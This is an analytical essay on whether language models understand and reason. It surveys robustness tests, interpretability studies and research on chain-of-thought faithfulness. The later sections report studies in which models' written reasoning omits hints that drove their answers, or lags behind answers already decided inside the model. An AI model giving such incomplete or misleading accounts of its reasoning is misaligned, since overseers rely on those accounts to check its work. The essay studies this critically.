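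With 1,024 people in the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original questions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. The newer GPT-5.4, when set to reason at length, got more than 99% right in both wordings, averaged over lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it got 94% of the original questions right but only 65% of the reworded ones, when guessing would get 50%.

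Jiang and Zhai rightly conclude that even strong models don't apply the rule reliably across the whole family of questions. But a person who had to read more than 2,000 shuffled sentences would make mistakes too, and nobody would infer that they didn't know what "behind" means. However, GPT-4.1's accuracy across all lengths up to 1,024 also fell from 93.1% to 70.9% when Jiang and Zhai described the same lines of people using "left" and "right" instead of "in front of" and "behind". The model answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although the right answer was "yes" only half the time. The lines were no longer than before, so the amount of reading can't explain the drop.

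### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, such as a speaker's knowledge of grammar, from performance, what the speaker actually says. A tired person may produce an ungrammatical sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may also fail at a task despite having the relevant capacity, because something else about the task interferes.

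Models used to have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. People often cited this failure as proof that models were stupid, but Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to a problem with eyesight. Voudouris and colleagues give a similar explanation for mistakes with large numbers. A model may receive common numbers such as 99 and 100 as single units, which makes it hard to add 100100100 and 999999. When researchers reduced this problem, models did far better at arithmetic.

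That improvement matters because without such evidence people could excuse any failure by appealing to competence. Someone who says that a model has a hidden capacity should name the obstacle to using it and predict that the model will succeed without that obstacle. Pi and colleagues ran this kind of test, and it showed what GPT-4 could and couldn't do.

People make systematic mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although Noah built the Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given this answer even when the mother, not the father, died in the story. In both cases a familiar question seems to prompt a familiar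 answer too quickly.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever describe trying something similar with the puzzle about a farmer who has to take a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river. They changed the boat so it could hold everything at once, but ChatGPT still had the farmer go back and forth. When they told it to read carefully and not assume it had seen the puzzle before, it put everything in the boat. They compare ChatGPT to a student who reads too fast. The comparison is fair, but the warning also revealed that the puzzle was unusual. ChatGPT could solve the new puzzle, but noticing that a problem has changed is part of understanding it.

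### The whole hog

Cappelen and Dever defend the "Whole Hog Thesis" that models such as ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans. This is a much stronger claim than that models have a few hidden capacities. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers us when we ask for the capital of France. They then argue that one mental capacity implies another. Anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows something about it, and whatever it knows, it believes. Answering is an action, actions come from intentions, and having intentions means having goals. Choosing actions that serve a goal requires reasoning.

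They offer these connections as evidence, not definitions. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have good reason to think he is the murderer, even though he could conceivably be innocent. Similarly, they say, the mere possibility of a machine like Block's table, which talks without thinking, gives us no reason to doubt that ChatGPT understands us.

Lists of failures threaten the first step of this argument because they suggest that ChatGPT never understood the questions. Cappelen and Dever reply that people fail in all these ways too. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, and one who is asked for the capital of Missouri might say that he flew in a helicopter yesterday. Nobody doubts that he has beliefs. They answer the objection that models fail at strangely easy tasks by saying that what is easy depends on a system's history. People who look at the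 inside of a hollow mask see a face that bulges outwards, because nearly all the faces they have seen do, but this doesn't show that they can't see. A model has a different history, so we should expect it to have different illusions.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a few bad mistakes prove that a machine has no mind. It is less effective against the robustness strategy, which is to look for another explanation of the successes. GPT-3.5's answer about Mark and the cat suggests that its other answers didn't come from beliefs, because a model that was just completing a familiar kind of story would get the original right and the altered version wrong. The boy's remark about the helicopter doesn't suggest this about his other answers. We also have many other reasons to credit children with minds, whereas for a language model, good answers are most of the evidence.

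The connections between capacities can also work against Cappelen and Dever. They admit that if ChatGPT turned out to lack one of these capacities, it would be very hard to maintain that it has the rest. The modest inflationism of Grzankowski and colleagues doesn't have this problem. On their view, a model could know that Paris is the capital of France even if it didn't know what Mark believes about the cat.

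### Understanding some of it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a capacity as something a system either has or lacks. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how finely to divide capacities, and how far a system may differ from people before we should deny that it has a given capacity. "Theory of mind" covers several abilities, and in Pi and colleagues' experiment GPT-4 was good at one and bad at another.

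Recent models are also uneven at research. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested them on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models with a particular benchmark in mind, and that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch's tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results as it would a person's work.

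*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Yet two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

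These results show that the question "Does it understand research?" is too broad. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, but someone who knew only this might wrongly expect them to be good at recognising which of their findings matter. The results don't show that the models understand nothing about research, since a bright new graduate might not meet Epoch's standard either.

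### When a failure does count

Voudouris and colleagues describe a case in which failure is strong evidence against a capacity. Neural networks can recognise objects in photographs very accurately, sometimes more accurately than people. But when researchers change the photographs in ways that people can't see, the networks' accuracy collapses. The networks relied mostly on superficial features such as textures, which explains both their success on ordinary photographs and their failure on the altered ones, so we no longer need to suppose that they recognise objects as people do.

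A model's trouble with the letters in "strawberry", by contrast, is not evidence of how it answers questions on other subjects. A failure counts against understanding when the altered question would be no harder for someone who understood, when nothing else got in the model's way, such as length or letters it can't see, and when a simpler ability would also explain its successes. Even then, it may be better to credit the system with a narrower ability than with none. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a safecracker who can open mechanical and digital locks but not ones that read fingerprints. He would still be useful to robbers who chose banks with locks he can open.

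Suppose the viewer of the map animation invents a projection that enlarges places near the equator and shrinks places near the poles, then asks GPT-6 Astra how Greenland would look. Miscounting the letters in "Greenland" wouldn't matter, and a slip in a long calculation of Greenland's exact area on the new map would matter a little. But if the model answers that Greenland would look far too big, the viewer should suspect that its good answer about the Mercator map only repeated a familiar remark about Greenland. The viewer might still trust it on the Mercator map, but not on projections that few people have written about.

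## What has been found inside the models?

GPT-6 Astra might correctly answer a question about a new map projection by adapting a passage about a similar map. Anyone who thinks that understanding a subject means having an internal model of it will therefore want researchers to look inside the system for a structure that matches the subject and helps produce the answers.

### Decoding and intervention

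As a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations carry information about whether an island lies in the tropics. They give the model thousands of sentences about islands, record the activations, and label each sentence "tropical" or "not tropical". Then they train a small separate program, called a probe, to recover the labels from the activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

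w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights (one for each activation), and b is a single number. A result above zero means "tropical". If the probe is right about sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations carry the information, and researchers say that they can decode it.

However, the model may not use this information, and the probe may have picked up something that merely goes along with being tropical, such as talk of beaches. Researchers therefore also change the activations directly. They might subtract a multiple of w until the probe reads "not tropical", while keeping the sentence the same. If the model then answers that a Mercator map makes the island look much too large, it was probably using the pattern. If its answer turns into gibberish, they may only have damaged the model.

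### A board the network never saw

The best-known study of this kind is Kenneth Li and colleagues' 2023 work on the Othello network that Goldstein and Levinstein use as an example. Beckmann and Queloz explain why the game makes a good test. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so who played on a square doesn't reveal whose disc is there now. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to predict moves that were nearly always legal. Li and colleagues left all games with a certain opening, a quarter of the possible games, out of its training data, and its predictions in those games were still nearly always legal.

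Li and colleagues could decode nearly every square from the trained network but not from an untrained one, so the information came from training. But they needed a nonlinear probe, which might have computed much of the board state itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked almost perfectly if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and had apparently represented the board from the point of view of whoever moves next.

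Li and colleagues also changed the network's activations so that the probe read a different disc on one square. The list of moves given to the network stayed the same, but its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The network can't have memorized moves for those boards, so it must have been using its record of the squares to choose moves.

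### From a memorised table to a rule

In another study, Nanda and colleagues watched a small network go from memorising answers to calculating them. They trained it on some of the 12,769 possible sums in addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is one full turn plus 13, so the answer is 13. At first the network got the sums in its training data right and most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose suddenly to nearly 100%. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, the philosopher David Freeborn reports seeing the same sudden change in a similar network.

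Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does. It represents each number as a position on a circle, so that 55 is 55/113 of a full turn, and adds two numbers by combining their turns. For this it uses formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score of roughly

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The right answer gets the highest score because the cosine of zero is 1. A single circle with k = 1 would be too imprecise, since 12 and 14 would score 0.998 when the right answer, 13, scores 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles with different values of k. If k were 28, for example, each step would be about a quarter turn, and 14 would score only 0.01. But 17, four steps away from 13, would score 0.998, so the network would need another circle to rule it out.

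At several points in training, the researchers switched off either this calculation or everything else to see how well the network did with what remained. The calculation had begun to form while the network was still getting new sums wrong. Accuracy on new sums jumped later, as training removed the memorised answers. The researchers had encouraged this with a penalty for large weights, which is higher when the network stores thousands of separate answers. Freeborn notes that without such a penalty, the network goes on memorising.

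So a network rewarded only for right answers can learn the rule that produces them. But the researchers had chosen a subject with one simple rule and had penalised the alternative to learning it, and most subjects in a language model's training text have no such rule.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use modular addition as their main example of principled understanding, in which one rule replaces a list of facts. But the network can only use its rule to add numbers modulo 113, whereas a child who understands clocks can apply the same idea to days of the week.

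The Othello network is their example of state-of-the-world understanding where the facts keep changing. For fixed facts, they cite a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, a far larger model than the other two. Given the text "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude reached "basketball" by at least two routes. The words "plays" and "sport" made sports in general more likely, including football, while the name strengthened basketball and suppressed the alternatives. The first route is closer to a habit of language, and the second looks like a stored fact about Jordan.

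As evidence of conceptual understanding, Beckmann and Queloz cite a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The pattern responded most strongly only when the bridge was present, so it wasn't simply a pattern for bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

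This shows that the pattern affects what Claude writes. But nobody who understood what the bridge was would give that answer, so the intervention is less convincing as evidence of understanding than the one on the Othello network, where changing a disc led the network to choose moves that made sense on the changed board.

### Lost in Manhattan

A network can also predict well and yet seem to have a very inaccurate picture of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from the shortest routes between pairs of places, and another from routes that wandered at random. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest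 possible.

Legal moves can be poor evidence that a model has a map of the board, though. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

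They therefore used a harder test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, whatever is a legal way to continue one is a legal way to continue the other. In symbols, if s₁ and s₂ are two such routes and L(s) is the set of continuations that the network accepts after s, then

L(s₁) = L(s₂)

The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test, and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also forced detours by replacing some of the shortest-route network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. They also drew the map implied by the random-route network's directions, which included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets.

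Language models had similar problems. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues fixed who sat where. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it allowed the same further statements after each set.

Vafa and colleagues also tested Li's two Othello networks. The one trained on random legal games did well, but the one trained on championship games usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same position. It also failed immediately when forced to make unexpected moves. Beckmann and Queloz had been more impressed by the championship network, because squares all over the board influenced its choices, as they do for an expert. Some of that influence may have come from squares the network should have ignored.

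### A good map and a poor sense of position

Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the taxi network trained on random routes. They found a pattern for nearly every intersection, and could decode the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. The network also represented which streets led from one intersection to the next, and had something like a compass that pointed towards the destination.

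To test whether the network used the patterns for intersections, they looked for pairs of intersections one move away from the same destination, such as one just south of it and one just west of it. When the taxi was at the first intersection, they replaced its pattern with the pattern for the second. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the move that would have been right from the second intersection. It never chose that move without the replacement, and chose it in only 8% of trials when they put in the pattern for a random intersection.

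The network's illegal turns mostly came from errors in how it represented its position. Its patterns for different intersections overlap, and on long journeys far from the destination the signal for the true position weakens, so the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

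A claim of hidden competence needs this kind of evidence. The remaining failures on detours suggest that the repair was incomplete or that the network has other weaknesses. But an incoherent map drawn from a network's mistakes doesn't prove that the map inside is incoherent. Vafa and colleagues had considered whether the network had the right map and just made occasional slips. They rejected this because adding random errors to correct routes damaged the reconstructed map much less than the network's own errors did. Errors from mistaking one place for another aren't random, though, so they may distort the reconstruction more.

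Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% of the intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on slightly varied routes, although both had a working compass. Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about these two networks. In both the taxi and the Othello studies, the networks with better maps had learned from random behaviour, perhaps because such behaviour takes a learner to places that skilled people avoid. Language models may be at a disadvantage because people don't write at random, though the models' training text is also far more varied than a collection of taxi routes.

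### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and another group of colleagues ran a similar test on physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict the paths of planets, which it did very accurately. Newton explained such paths by a force that weakens with the square of the distance:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network had learned anything like this, they gave it a little further training on examples of the forces themselves. A network that already represented gravity should have generalised easily from a few examples. This one produced forces that followed a nonsensical law.

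*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares prediction without the right mechanism to the work of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. Kepler understood a good deal about orbits without knowing the law of gravity. The comparison suggests that the network may also understand something about orbits, even though researchers did not find Newton's law in it. But it would be a mistake to infer from its accurate predictions that it had discovered the law.

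Freeborn tried to get a network to work out the orbit of Mars from the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations, as Kepler had done. A network that learned only to match dates with positions in the sky fitted curves to the observations but couldn't describe the orbit. When Freeborn built in the assumptions that Mars moves around the Sun in an ellipse and follows Kepler's law about its speed, the system estimated the ellipse's eccentricity at about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn accepts that much of this success may be due to the assumptions.

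### Real but fractured

Freeborn thinks these mixed results are typical. According to his fractured understanding hypothesis, deep learning systems often understand some properties of their subjects, but as a patchwork of regularities that each hold in a limited area. The variables inside a network usually don't match the natural ones, such as the eccentricity of an orbit. A network may also rely on something that predicts well only in its training data. A small change to a question can then lead the network to use a part of the patchwork that doesn't work.

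Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks can fit their data in many ways, most of which are patchworks. Training improves a network in small steps, so it tends to find local solutions before general ones. And once a patchwork predicts well, little in the training pushes the network to replace it with something simpler, though the penalty for large weights did so in the case of modular addition.

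Studies of language models support him. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms in which a model had a mechanism that correctly followed the logical form, but mechanisms that responded to the content often overpowered it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, such as that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. In a 2025 study, Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. Claude's two routes to the sum of 36 and 59 also show separate mechanisms contributing to one answer.

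The hypothesis explains how the same model can solve a hard problem and fail an easy variation of it. Freeborn claims only that fractured understanding is common, so neither a single unified network nor a single bad failure would settle whether he is right. He also admits that much human understanding is a patchwork. A physicist who catches a ball probably isn't using Newton's laws, and on the Moon would probably miss a ball thrown there. But people can sometimes replace their patchworks with explicit principles, and Beckmann and Queloz consider this striving for simple principles a good reason to trust human understanding more than a model's.

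### Can researchers read beliefs off a network?

The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers*, an account of his recent work, reports his view that finding a concept inside a model doesn't show what the model believes or wants. A pattern for "war", for example, doesn't show whether a system believes that a war is happening or is trying to start one. Chalmers wants researchers to identify attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. Ideally, they would keep a running record of these attitudes, which he calls a thought log. A chess program's log might record that its goal is to win, that it gives a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it therefore intends to make that move.

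Chalmers considers two principles for deciding what an internal state means. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with in the world, and probes test for this correlation. On the use principle, a state represents cats if it leads the system to use the word "cat" or respond to cats, and interventions come closer to testing for this effect. Chalmers thinks none of today's methods can produce a thought log. Probes must be trained for particular propositions, and they mostly find states that resemble beliefs rather than goals. Other methods find millions of concepts but rarely show how the model combines them into a claim. A model's written account of its own reasoning is often unreliable.

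A proposition decoded from a model's activations might also be one the model attributes to somebody else. Suppose someone tells a model that Greenland is as large as Africa, and a probe then finds that proposition in the model's activations. The model may believe it, or may only be tracking what the person believes in order to correct it. To tell which, researchers would have to test whether the model relies on the proposition when it answers other questions, such as how long it would take to cross Greenland.

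A more general objection is that patterns can be decoded from systems that nobody credits with understanding. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. Someone with the right background knowledge could still find jet streams in its simulated winds, but few people would say that the model understands them. They reply that the Othello network's record of the board is simple enough for a linear probe to read, that its patterns for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that changing the record changes the moves. The last point is the strongest, but it doesn't fully separate the two cases, because changing the winds in a jet stream would also change the climate model's forecast. A better answer may be that the climate model does represent jet streams, but that representing something is only part of understanding it.

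Chalmers doesn't require consciousness for the attitudes he has in mind. He is willing to say that even a thermostat has, in a generalised sense, a goal and something like a belief about the temperature. We could therefore learn from a complete thought log what a system's states do and what they are about on some theory of meaning, but not whether they are beliefs in the sense that ours are.

### What inspection can and can't settle

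Someone who holds a model-based account of understanding can learn a great deal from these methods. They can show whether a network contains a structure that matches its subject, whether it uses that structure, and when it stops using it. They have already shown that the Othello and modular addition networks aren't tables of memorised answers like Block's. They can't settle how good the match has to be before we call it understanding, so two people could accept every finding about the taxi network and still disagree about whether it understands Manhattan.

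These findings wouldn't persuade Searle. The man in the Chinese room could carry out the Othello network's arithmetic by hand, including the calculations that keep track of "mine" and "yours". If a researcher replaced some of his numbers, the man would produce different moves, as the network did, but he still wouldn't know he was playing a game. For Searle, a map inside the network is just more syntax, and its resemblance to a board or a city means something only to the people who notice it. Freeborn's account doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that a physical state can be about something if it plays the right role in prediction and action. Searle denied that this role is enough, but he never said what else researchers should look for.

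## When a model writes out its steps, is it reasoning?

Reasoning models write a chain of thought in ordinary language before they answer, which may seem to show how they got there without the need for probes. If asked about the island that moves from 60 degrees to the equator, such a model might write that the Mercator projection doubles lengths at 60 degrees, that doubling lengths makes areas four times as large, and that the island will shrink to a quarter of its drawn size. A person who worked this out on paper would be reasoning. The 2022 paper that made chains of thought popular left open whether a network that writes them is reasoning too.

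"Reasoning" can mean at least three things. In the least demanding sense, it means getting from premises to a conclusion that follows from them. The text about the island does this, but so does the homework of a student who looked up the answer and then wrote a derivation to match.

In a more demanding sense of "reasoning", the steps must produce the conclusion, and must do so because of their content. If writing out the steps only calmed a student enough to remember the answer, the steps would have helped without being reasons for it.

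In the most demanding sense, someone who reasons accepts a conclusion because they take the premises to support it. A pocket calculator goes through steps that produce its answer, but it presumably doesn't take those steps to support the answer.

A reader can check whether a model's conclusion follows from the steps it wrote, but researchers have to run experiments to find out whether those steps produced the conclusion. It is less clear what experiment could show that the model takes its premises to support its conclusion.

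### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple questioned in *The Illusion of Thinking* whether reasoning models could even keep their steps correct. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules, and had a program check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involve jumping checkers and stacks of blocks.

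Each model made 25 attempts at each size. On the smallest puzzles, models that answered without a chain of thought did at least as well as reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed almost every time on large ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the tower with five disks but not with eight. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models wrote shorter chains of thought, even though they were well below their length limit. Giving them a procedure for solving the puzzle made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had no general ability to solve such problems. Their argument applies the robustness strategy to planning.

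*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the model Claude Opus, soon pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Apple's group had counted models as failing when they didn't solve these puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much text a model would write out. When asked for a short program that prints the 32,767 moves for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models usually wrote a correct one. Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for a firm result.

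Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger puzzles. But the models had already been failing the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves. His argument about output length is weaker, because by his own estimate of ten tokens a move, the eight-disk solution needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write up to 64,000. They typically went wrong at around move 40. Being able to write the program is modest evidence of reasoning, since it is a standard one that the models had probably seen in training.

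In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that output length couldn't be the obstacle. It still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it got 100 pairs across in a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

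Even a small error rate per move would produce something like the collapse that Apple's group found. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would finish the five-disk tower in 73% of attempts, the eight-disk tower in 8%, and the ten-disk tower about once in 30,000 attempts. A constant error rate can't easily explain everything, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve.

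Keller and Eisenmann note that language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same year. Models of that period were evidently bad at carrying out a routine procedure for hundreds of steps, as many people would be, but that doesn't mean they weren't reasoning when they got three steps right in a problem about an island.

### Do the steps produce the answer?

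One way to find out whether an answer depends on a written step is to change the step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, collected chains of thought that had led Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, to correct answers. They altered one step, for instance by turning a 2 into a 7, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on a test of general knowledge, and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems.

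The harder problems had received different kinds of alteration, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in difficult arithmetic problems, and 64.5% of these changes led to wrong answers. When the model answered wrongly, its continuation usually contained more of the inserted material than when its answer stayed correct, so the content of the step seems to have mattered.

A model that ignores a planted error may still be using its written steps. A good mathematician who finds a 7 where the problem has a 2 will go back to the 2. But Gemma pointed out the error in only 1.6% of the school mathematics cases, and otherwise almost always carried on as if it weren't there. A small model with extra training in reasoning followed planted errors less often than Gemma did. It may have relied less on its written steps or checked them more.

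Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model while it is still writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations at successive points in its chain of thought. They also interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and had another model judge whether the text so far had reached a conclusion.

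On questions that mostly needed recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right near the start, while the text still read as if the model were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how the probe and the reader of the text improved as the chain went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the harder science questions.

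The same model can therefore work out one answer in its text but only write up another that it already has. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other findings that fit this, including that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do well. A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token, so on a long problem it helps to write down intermediate results and use them later. The same paper mentions a proposal to regard a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. Similarly, the small digits that people write above a column of figures are part of doing the sum, even if nobody else could make sense of them.

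### What the text leaves out

A chain of thought may contribute to an answer but leave out something else that influenced the answer. To test for this, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B. If the model then switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on twelve models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the user's opinion 53.9% of the time, but an answer they had apparently given earlier only 35.5% of the time.

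How often a model is found to acknowledge a hint also depends on which part of its output researchers check. A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reports a similar gap for Qwen3-8B. When the hint drove the answer, the model acknowledged it in the full output more than 90% of the time, but in the final answer only 24.4% to 40.9% of the time.

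Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. That goes further than the evidence, because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the chain. Qwen3-8B also often discussed the hint when a probe found no sign that the model had relied on it, so mentioning the hint doesn't always mean that it influenced the answer. The percentages are also rough, as Young notes that three ways of scoring the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

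*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to consider B first, but the model might then choose B because of the reasons it writes down. The text would be incomplete but not false. This defence works only if the reasons could have counted against B. If the model would have written an equally confident case for whichever option the professor favoured, the reasons did not affect its choice.

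People often leave such influences out of their explanations too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nobody concludes from this that people never reason, so a model's failure to report an influence can't by itself show that the model doesn't reason.

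The comparison is imperfect because the shoppers explained their choices afterwards, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59 was more like the shoppers' explanations.

### Useful nonsense

Chains of thought make models more accurate, but an experiment with mazes suggests that this gain is not good evidence that the steps do what they appear to do. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30-by-30 grid. A network trained only on mazes and their solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes. For a second network, the training data also included, before each solution, the record of a search by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. This network solved 79.9%. A third network,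 trained with search records from other mazes, solved 83.3%.

The third network wrote a search record before every solution, but the record was never valid for the maze it was solving. The record helped the network in some way, but not by giving reasons for the route, much as writing helped the student who only needed to calm down. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that the help comes from a consistent pattern in the training data. They also took a network that had learned from correct records and trained it further, rewarding it only for correct solutions. On one type of maze, its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Developers of reasoning models often reward correct answers in the same way.

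The same research group wants people to stop calling a model's intermediate text "thinking". In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) ask whether the text leads to the answer in any logical way. They set aside whether models reason like humans, which is hard to pin down. They speculate that the text may work as an addition to the prompt that happens to make a right answer more likely, in which case it wouldn't need to be readable. An early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed English and Chinese, and its answers became less accurate when DeepSeek retrained it to write readable English. They also describe an experiment in which people who saw a model's intermediate text, or a summary of it, became more willing to accept its answer, right or wrong.

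That last result is a good reason not to trust an answer just because its chain of thought sounds sensible. But the wider claim goes too far, because the maze networks show only that intermediate text can help without being relevant. When Gemma worked on hard problems, changing the content of a step often changed the answer.

Kambhampati and colleagues also object to taking the word "aha" in a chain of thought as a sign of sudden insight, because they think a model has no internal state that could suddenly change. But Boppana and colleagues found that such remarks appear almost only in responses where their probes show a large shift in the answer the model is heading towards. The remarks therefore seem to be connected to changes inside the model, although the researchers couldn't establish that the remark and the shift come at the same moment.

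### Patterns and norms

Some philosophers would say a model isn't reasoning even if its chain of thought is valid and the steps do produce its answer. According to Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), Sambrotta argued in 2025 that language models follow statistical patterns and not norms of inference. The argument draws on Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, for whom reasoning belongs to a "logical space of reasons", where people are answerable for what they say. Someone who says that an island lies at 60 degrees and that lengths double there is committed to its area being four times too large, and others can fairly accuse them of a mistake if they deny it. A planet that strayed from its usual path would break a pattern without making a mistake.

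A model's output can be mistaken, but Sambrotta's supporters can say that only we hold that output to a standard. They need to explain what it would take for the model to hold itself to one. When a model withdraws a claim after a user points out a contradiction, it may do so only because such objections are usually followed by retractions in its training text. A fairer test would include bad objections, since a model that gives up a correct answer whenever someone complains is responding to pressure. If it yields only to good objections, it is responding to something much more like reasons.

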